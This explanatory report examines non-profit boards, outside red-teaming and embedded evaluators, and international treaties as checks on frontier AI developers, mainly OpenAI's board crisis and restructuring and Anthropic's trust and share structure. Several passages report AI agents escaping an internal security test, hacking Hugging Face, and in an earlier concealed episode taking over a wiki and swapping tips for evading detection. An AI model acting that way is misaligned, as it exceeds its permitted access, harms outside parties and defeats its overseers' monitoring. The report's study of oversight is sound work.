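# Non-profit oversight, international treaties and third-party red-teaming as ways to govern advanced AI, and their limits

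## What are the three proposals, and what is each meant to prevent?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People who worry about what such models might do, including many who build them, have proposed three ways for outsiders to keep these companies in check. Non-profit oversight gives people who do not profit from the company power over it, usually through board seats. Third-party red-teaming has outside experts test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An international treaty would commit states to common limits on AI development and give them some way to check that other states comply.

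The three are not rival answers to one question. Each targets a different failure, though all the failures grow out of the same situation.

### The builder is also the judge

A frontier developer trains a model and then decides whether it is safe enough to sell. CBS News reported in November 2025, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, made up of employees, stress-tests each new version of the company's model, Claude, especially for whether it could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Most large developers have a similar team. But these testers work for a company that loses money when a launch is delayed, and their employer can overrule them.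 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make such decisions.

Competition makes the judgement harder to get right. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to put safety ahead of speed, and some former employees think rivalry with OpenAI has strained that mission (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The company has also had public shareholders since November 2026. Before its shares began trading on Nasdaq, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026, *Anthropic*). Some of its customers are governments, which may want fewer limits on a model, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

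### Three failures

Non-profit oversight is meant to stop profit from overriding safety inside a company. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can replace any who give up too much revenue for the sake of caution. The threat of being replaced weakens if people with no financial stake choose the directors instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of this kind and elects a majority of the company's board. OpenAI began as a non-profit.

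A public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, is weaker than this but easily mistaken for it. Anthropic is also one of these. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the directors of such a corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to balance them, so a member of the public who thinks the company has betrayed its purpose cannot. Stockholders also still elect the board unless the company arranges otherwise. The legal form therefore allows directors to sacrifice profit for safety, but does not put anyone in place to insist on it.

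Third-party red-teaming is meant to catch errors that the developer misses or hides. A developer may miss a danger because its staff share the same assumptions about how the model behaves, and outside experts can help by bringing a different view. It may also have an incentive to hide a danger, and outside experts don't help much if the company decides what they may examine and publish. Both have happened at OpenAI. In July 2026 its agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) broke out of an internal security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed that breach, but Nolan reports that researchers later found an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet. In that episode, its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for evading detection.

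A treaty is meant to stop a race that no company or state can leave on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each go fast or be careful. If the rival is careful, going fast wins the lead. If the rival goes fast, being careful loses the market and adds little safety, because the rival's dangerous model exists anyway. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both be careful. The same reasoning applies to two states. A conscientious board cannot solve this because it can only slow its own company, and a skilled outside tester cannot solve it either. An agreement could, if each side trusted the other to keep it, so a treaty depends on verification (how the parties check on one another) and enforcement (what happens to a party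 that cheats).

### Four tests for any check

The three proposals are very different, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each: whom does it bind, what does it let overseers see, what can it stop, and how hard is it to remove or ignore?

For example, when a company on an American stock exchange hires an outside auditor, the auditor's work binds only that company. The auditor can see the ledgers, contracts and bank records behind the accounts. It cannot stop a bad deal, but it can refuse to sign the accounts, and a listed company needs that signature. The company can dismiss its auditor, but it must announce the change within days to investors, who will want to know the reason.

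A bank examiner does better on the last question. Regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. The bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and most of their strength comes from that independence. This matters here because Anthropic has used the same comparison for its own plan.

### What developers themselves have asked for

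One might expect the companies to resist all this. Several of their leaders have asked for it, in public and in some detail.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Fortune (2026). The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. They argued that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that if they are, capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may then need "the option to buy time", they wrote, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing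 down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the letter as a request for the ability to brake if necessary, and notes how much the signers' personal comments differ. The letter did not ask for a pause. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become too broad. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms before the government stepped in. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company,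 in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is good evidence that people inside the race see it as a trap, but weak evidence that they will leave it, because a signature doesn't commit any employer to anything.

Amodei went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with his two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents pursued a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is one well-placed person's forecast, and the essay's opening pages give no calculation to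 support it. His case for slowing down rests at least as much on what researchers could learn in the extra time. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argues that studying current models is much more informative, and that an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk.

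By "pacing" Amodei does not mean halting training. He means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside testers continuing access, much like an employee's. The team verifies that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess the training process as well as the finished model.
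2. Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Nolan gives his suggested starting point, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators, the one step it could take without anyone else's consent, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Rivals that agree to limit what they build may break competition law, which is why Amodei wanted antitrust waivers, and a global agreement needs governments to take part.

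The plan includes two of the three checks. Embedded evaluators are a stronger form of third-party red-teaming, and global coordination is the treaty, or the beginnings of one. The plan leaves out non-profit oversight, since no step concerns who controls the company. Anthropic already had its trust and its public benefit charter, and its chief executive still concluded that it needed testers inside the company and limits that also applied to its rivals.

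The banking comparison is also his, and it is looser than it sounds because Anthropic chose its own evaluators, while banks may not choose their examiners. The company admits that the parallel is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* noted when the first team arrived in October.

### Agreement on the direction, not on the design

Within two days the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had voiced support. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compared the positions of four AI company heads and found that each had backed something different.

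Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, but he disagreed with Amodei about the law. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes a post in which Altman welcomed federal rules but saw no need to wait for them, or for an antitrust exemption, before starting. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" without specifying what he was right about. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Musk also recirculated his earlier suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release.

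Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind pointed to a plan he had published in July, the most developed alternative. He wants the United States to create a standards body funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government, modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Developers would submit their frontier models up to 30 days before launch, and the body would test them for cyber and biological risk, ways around their safeguards, and signs of deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling the model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. As Infobae observes, Amodei would have the company hire an evaluator to work inside it, while Hassabis would put the evaluator outside the company, under government supervision. By the four tests, the embedded evaluator probably sees more, because it can follow a model through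 training. The standards body could stop more once it became mandatory, and a developer could not choose a more lenient one.

Others rejected the premise. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026) reported Mark Zuckerberg of Meta's view that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to act on safety by itself. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with President Trump that the industry needs no new regulation, and favored applying existing liability law first. Their argument has some merit for harms that a court can trace and put a price on. It is much weaker for the case Amodei fears, where the damage could exceed anything a company could pay, and it does not resolve the prisoner's dilemma.

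Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, moves from promises towards law. It calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but asks for legislation based on five principles, which Mynavi News sets out in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release. Government bodies or government-approved third parties would carry out tests and audits. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers would wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The authorities could block a model's training or deployment if its safeguards fell short of its abilities.

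Anthropic has begun to act on parts of this alone. It delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and is trying out a 14-day waiting period. The delay is a real sacrifice, but the trial period also shows how far one company will go by itself, since it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will lead competitors to improve theirs, which he calls a "race to the top", and he admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes a harsher view. He argues that this approach also spurs competitors towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that Anthropic's safety standards are too low to make that a good trade.

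### Binding a company and binding a government

All five of these principles and most of the proposals above apply to companies, and the prospects there are not bad. A charter can give trustees the votes to replace directors, a contract can guarantee evaluators the right to publish, and a statute can let an agency block a release.

Whether a check does its intended job is a separate question from whether it can bind a government, and people on both sides confuse the two. Independent trustees who choose a company's board have no authority over a defence ministry that wants the company's limits on the use of its model removed. A supporter who cites the trustees as proof that those limits are secure overlooks this. Outside testing is meant to find flaws that the developer missed, which is useful whoever the customer is, even if a sceptic objects that no tester could have restrained the Pentagon.

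Hassabis, Amodei and the letter's signers all turn to governments for enforcement, but governments also buy the models and compete with other states to have the best ones. An agency that can block an unsafe model could use the same power to pressure its developer for other ends. Of the three checks, only a treaty has states as its parties, and it binds only those that join. Inside a country, a legislature or a court has to restrain a ministry, and none of the three proposals creates either.

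## What happened when OpenAI's non-profit board used its power?

OpenAI offers the best test so far of non-profit oversight, because its board used its strongest power when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

### A company that its investors did not control

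Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can), benefits all of humanity. A non-profit has no shareholders, so nobody can vote out its directors for earning too little. It also can't sell shares, and training large models cost far more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit has always controlled this subsidiary.

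Investors in the subsidiary got a claim on its profits but no say in who ran it. The non-profit's directors did that, and their legal duty was to the mission. A cap limited what each investor could earn, at 100 times the original stake for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI also reserved AGI itself for the non-profit to govern. As Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the directors could have decided never to sell it. (Not For Private Gain is a coalition of legal advocates and former OpenAI staff that opposed the later restructuring.)

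On paper, OpenAI's non-profit board had about as much power as a private overseer can have. It could block any of the company's actions or shut the company down, and no investor could remove a director. Its access to information was weaker, because part-time directors learn about a company mostly from the executives they supervise.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that safety concerns reportedly also played a part, and that former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore better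 evidence on whether a board can remove a chief executive than on whether it will stop a dangerous model.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. By Monday it had offered to hire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to lead a new research group, with jobs for any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to Thrive Capital, an investment firm, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On Tuesday night the directors agreed to take Altman back under a new board.

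The directors lost because OpenAI depended on people, computers and money that they did not control, though nobody had shown that they lacked the authority to do what they did. Their charter could not stop researchers from resigning or investors from withholding the money that OpenAI would soon need, and it gave them no power over the computers, which Microsoft owned. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so the staff could have continued much of the same work there.

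Microsoft's offer made even the board's last resort, closing OpenAI, useless. The employees' letter alleged that the directors had told company leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That makes sense if closing OpenAI stops its research. But the research would have moved to Microsoft, an ordinary company with no non-profit above it, so even a director who cared only about the mission had good reason to give in.

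The directors might have done better if they had explained themselves. They told staff and investors almost nothing about their reasons, and people with shares to sell had little cause to assume those reasons were good. But if a board has to persuade its employees before it can act, it has much less power than its charter suggests.

### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. The company would become a public benefit corporation that ran its own affairs, and the non-profit would keep a minority stake and fund projects in health care, education and science.

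The obstacle was charity law. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that the state's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware non-profit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI gave up the plan in May 2025. That October, the two officials agreed not to object to a revised version in return for a list of commitments. The table, based on Not For Private Gain's comparison, gives the main differences.

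| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Who chooses the company's directors? | The non-profit runs the company directly | Shareholders | The non-profit |
| Who governs AGI? | The non-profit | No special role for the non-profit | No special role beyond its safety powers |
| What is the non-profit's financial share? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

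The non-profit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is called OpenAI Group. When the deal closed, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. Some thought the Foundation had sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites an argument by Zvi Mowshowitz that a fair price would have left the Foundation with more than half. The size of the stake matters less for oversight than the Foundation's separate Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

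Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to succeed. Removal over the Foundation's objection is therefore unlikely for now, but it becomes more likely as OpenAI issues new shares and dilutes the Foundation's stake.

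The most important commitments concern the Safety and Security Committee. The committee could only make recommendations when the board created it in May 2024, and Altman was one of the directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). It now belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas an ordinary public benefit corporation only has to balance the two.

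The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires senior executives to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

Some of these protections are weaker than they appear. The Foundation controls the company only while it holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. The Foundation must warn the attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control or of mission, which gives the state time to sue but no veto. Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for not publishing a September 2024 document that defines the committee's powers more fully.

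The Foundation's right to more shares may also discourage caution. The Foundation receives them if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for speed in the cases where its committee ought to insist on caution.

### A lawsuit, a delayed listing and new directors

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, tried to undo all this in court. He accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" and asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject his claims, and the judge adopted its verdict. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the jurors found that Musk sued too late, in 2024, because any harm to him came before cutoff dates in 2021 and 2022.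 The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he will appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and if the appeal fails, the two attorneys general are best placed to raise the question again.

OpenAI has meanwhile moved towards a stock market listing. It filed confidentially in June 2026 without setting a date, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety. By late October OpenAI was expected to list by early 2027, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026).

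The board has also grown to eleven members. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company in July. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021, to its board. He has also joined the safety committee. He and Kolter are the only two Foundation directors who don't also sit on the company's board, and two is the minimum the attorneys general required.

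### Too much freedom, or too little?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the new design repeats the old mistake. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they criticise companies that raise billions from investors and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to give up. They cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a precedent.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever investments. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion or more over the following months, though its failed bid for GSK's consumer health business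 in January 2022 also hurt the shares. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent. Two years later Unilever announced that it would separate its whole ice cream division. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) treats that decision as the approaching end of the partnership.

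Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The four directors who moved against Altman in 2023 thought he could not be trusted to run a safe company. Because they acted on that belief, three of them lost their seats to people he found more congenial. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, is still on both boards. Several safety-minded researchers also left. Fried told Gioino that the current directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023. He means that they can still override investors, and may set off another revolt that leaves their cause worse off. He and Reiter prefer Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because investors there can remove the guardians if enough of them agree.

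The comparison is imperfect because Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, which could settle the matter without the board's agreement, while OpenAI's Foundation has no parent company. But in both cases the board made a decision that the people who held the assets opposed, and those people got it reversed.

Other critics have the opposite worry, that these directors will never resist at all. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the company. The non-profit did try in 2023, but it did not succeed. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published a year after the deal, points out that nine of the eleven directors also serve the company. It adds that Altman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, which signed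 a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and that the chairman, Bret Taylor, runs a firm that is an OpenAI partner. The two criticisms are compatible, because the directors have wide legal freedom but the board OpenAI has had since 2023 is unlikely to test it.

OpenAI says the overlap between the boards avoids fragmented governance, and its *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The Foundation presents Christiano as an independent voice who will challenge prevailing assumptions. Even Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan. The committee could also block a release without putting the company's existence at risk. Doing so is a much smaller act than firing a chief executive, and employees who would resign over Altman's firing may well put up with a delayed model.

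It is hard to tell from outside whether it does. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that the committee has the final decision on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, and that Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's security incidents. A cancelled release would not prove much either, since managers can also shelve a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may also lack resources, because a few part-time directors cannot follow the work of thousands of engineers by themselves. The California memorandum lets the Foundation use the company's staff and research for free, but it sets no minimum level of resources for the committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that joining was no endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company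 by behaviour it can verify.

### A private check with the state behind it

In 2025, two elected state attorneys general did more to preserve non-profit control of OpenAI than the non-profit did. OpenAI's leadership had proposed giving up that control, and the attorneys general made it change the plan. They can also go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty, for example by releasing a dangerous model for commercial reasons. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Bonta's office is already investigating the Hugging Face attack. The attorneys general's power doesn't depend on the approval of employees or investors, as the 2023 board's did.

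This oversight depends on who is attorney general and what else that person wants. OpenAI's first commitment in the California memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state, which has nothing to do with safety, and the preamble dwells on the jobs and money the company brings. Fried expects that if the structure lowers the price of a share listing, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms, and they are free to agree. Their authority covers a charity and the company it controls, but not a federal customer such as the Pentagon, which has its own contract with OpenAI.

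## How much power does Anthropic's trust have?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose and remove four of the company's seven directors, which is enough to control the board, but it cannot give the company orders. It may also lack the final say over its own powers, since Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together.

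### A shareholder that wants no profit

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that the usual rules push directors to put shareholders' returns first, since only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, and directors are often paid in shares. This matters less to customers and suppliers, who can negotiate price and terms with a company. The public has no contract with an AI developer, so it can't charge the developer for the risk of a catastrophe. Economists call such harm to people outside a deal an externality. Anthropic expected AI to produce very large externalities before the law adapted to them.

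Anthropic's solution was to add a shareholder with no interest in profit. The trust holds a special share, Class T, which pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary business but elects and removes a set number of directors. That number rose in stages as time passed and the company raised money, and Anthropic promised that it would reach a majority of the board within four years. The trust is legally a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances profit and public benefit, as its legal form requires.

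Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business. As an example of their indirect influence, it said they could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test a model carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival reached the market first. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei. In principle, it could replace its four directors with people who would vote to dismiss him, though this would be slower than the route OpenAI's board took in 2023.

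The trustees also have a right to advance warning of some major decisions. According to the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the charter in force in early October 2026 included among these the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The trustees can't veto these decisions themselves, so if they object they have to act through the directors they chose. On most other matters they depend on what directors and managers tell them, much as OpenAI's part-time board did.

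### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah led charities in global development and health, and Zach Robinson led a charity called Effective Ventures US. The fifth, Paul Christiano, is an alignment researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic later said that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has a say in who oversees it. No trustee may have a financial stake in the company.

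Two of the first five trustees soon left. According to notes under the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Later appointees include the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Shah now chairs the trust. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That description seems fair, since only Christiano among the first five had made his career in technical alignment research. Whether this is a fault is less clear, because the trustees' main job is to pick directors, not to judge models.

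The directors the trust has picked so far also come from business and government. In October, its seats were held by Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Anthropic had not announced who appointed Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that the trust did. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

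The ban on financial stakes covers the trustees but not the directors they appoint. Hastings, a director the trustees chose, has 9,410 shares in the form of stock units, worth under $800,000 at the public offering price. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. These holdings give him a stake in the company, but they don't show that he would put profit first.

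Jay Kreps resigned from the trust's fourth board seat in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive normally broke ties, so Amodei could have decided any vote that split the two groups. The trust had no majority on the board during those months, although it had the right to one and its trustees could have secured it by filling the seat.

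### The founders' share and the employees' shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion in the share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a single Class F share, which belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. That percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues, so issuing them doesn't dilute the founders' control.

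Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can usually decide how to use the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions need more than four. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough members take part. Each founder also owns ordinary shares that carry about 1.6% of all votes, and can vote those shares as they please.

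The arrangement is meant to end when the founders leave. Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* (2026) explains that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust would then keep its board seats, and Class A shareholders would elect the other directors. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make a sudden takeover harder.

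Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". Those votes are very important if the matters include the trust.

### Four votes

The table shows who would win each of four disputed votes, assuming that at least four founders agree with one another.

| What the vote is about | Whose votes count | Who wins |
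|---|---|---|
| An ordinary shareholder proposal | Class F and Class A | The founders |
| A director outside the trust's seats | Class F and Class A | The founders |
| Removing a director the trust chose | Class T | The trust |
| Changing the trust's own powers | Founders and employees, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | Founders and employees, if they agree |

Suppose a group of pension funds proposes that Anthropic drop a safety practice that reduces its revenue. Even if every other investor supports the proposal, they can't reach half the votes without Founder LLC. They have a chance only if the founders are split, say three against three with one abstaining, because the Class F votes would then follow the investors' own. The trust has no vote on the proposal. But shareholder proposals at American companies are usually advisory, so a board with a majority of trust-appointed directors could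 decline to act even if the proposal passed.

The founders can also fill the three seats outside the trust's four, because under the prospectus those seats go to the general vote, which Founder LLC controls. Investors therefore lose the seat that Anthropic created in 2023 for its newer investors to fill, so that they would always have direct representation. Yasmin Razavi appears to have held that seat until the listing.

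The trust's power is strongest in protecting its directors from removal. Under Delaware law, if one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Investors angry about a delayed launch could not remove Hastings or Narasimhan on those grounds even if they all voted together, and neither could the founders. These directors need only the trustees' confidence, unless the rules change.

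Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a bad design, so in 2023 it included what it called "failsafe" provisions. These let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats. An earlier charter required either 85% of the general vote or a combination that included 75% of the founders' voting shares, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated fact-checking page.

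By early October 2026, loops had found no such override in the charter. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of other shareholders. Any way to overrule the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The prospectus came out three weeks later, and Mowshowitz concluded from it that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". He lists this among his ten main findings but gives no percentage there, so the last row of the table relies on his reading and does not show how many employees would have to agree.

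If the founders needed only a bare majority of staff, they might get it in any serious dispute with the trustees, since employees work for the founders and may never have met a trustee. A requirement of 85% would let a fairly small group of worried researchers block the change. If the old 85% rule applied to today's general vote, the founders would start with about 61% (the Class F share plus their own) and would need roughly six-tenths of everyone else's votes. The other shareholders hold 39% between them, so they could not reach 85% without the founders.

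The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the people who can apparently overrule them have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's shares were worth almost $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Class E shares pay nothing, but many of the employees who receive them also own shares that do pay.

Still, some override is reasonable. The trustees choose their own successors, so without one nobody could correct a trust that had become careless or strange. Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they at least have a longer record with that mission than a new shareholder has. Giving employees a formal vote may also be better than leaving them to threaten to quit, which is how OpenAI's staff, who had no vote, got their way in November 2023. Anthropic's staff could oppose the trustees without threatening to destroy the company,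 though they will also do so more readily because it is easier.

### Is the trust powerless?

The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* appeared on the forum LessWrong well before any of these terms were public. It argued that Anthropic had kept the important details secret, that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Some readers worried that Amazon and Google owned so much of Anthropic that profit-minded investors might easily assemble a supermajority. Others replied that the trust still had some power, even if shareholders could limit it.

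The critic also suspected that investors could give the trustees instructions, because the trust agreement let the company, and groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough, "enforce" the trust. In a follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the critic reported being told that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke their own rules. The critic welcomed this but had not verified it and was still somewhat suspicious.

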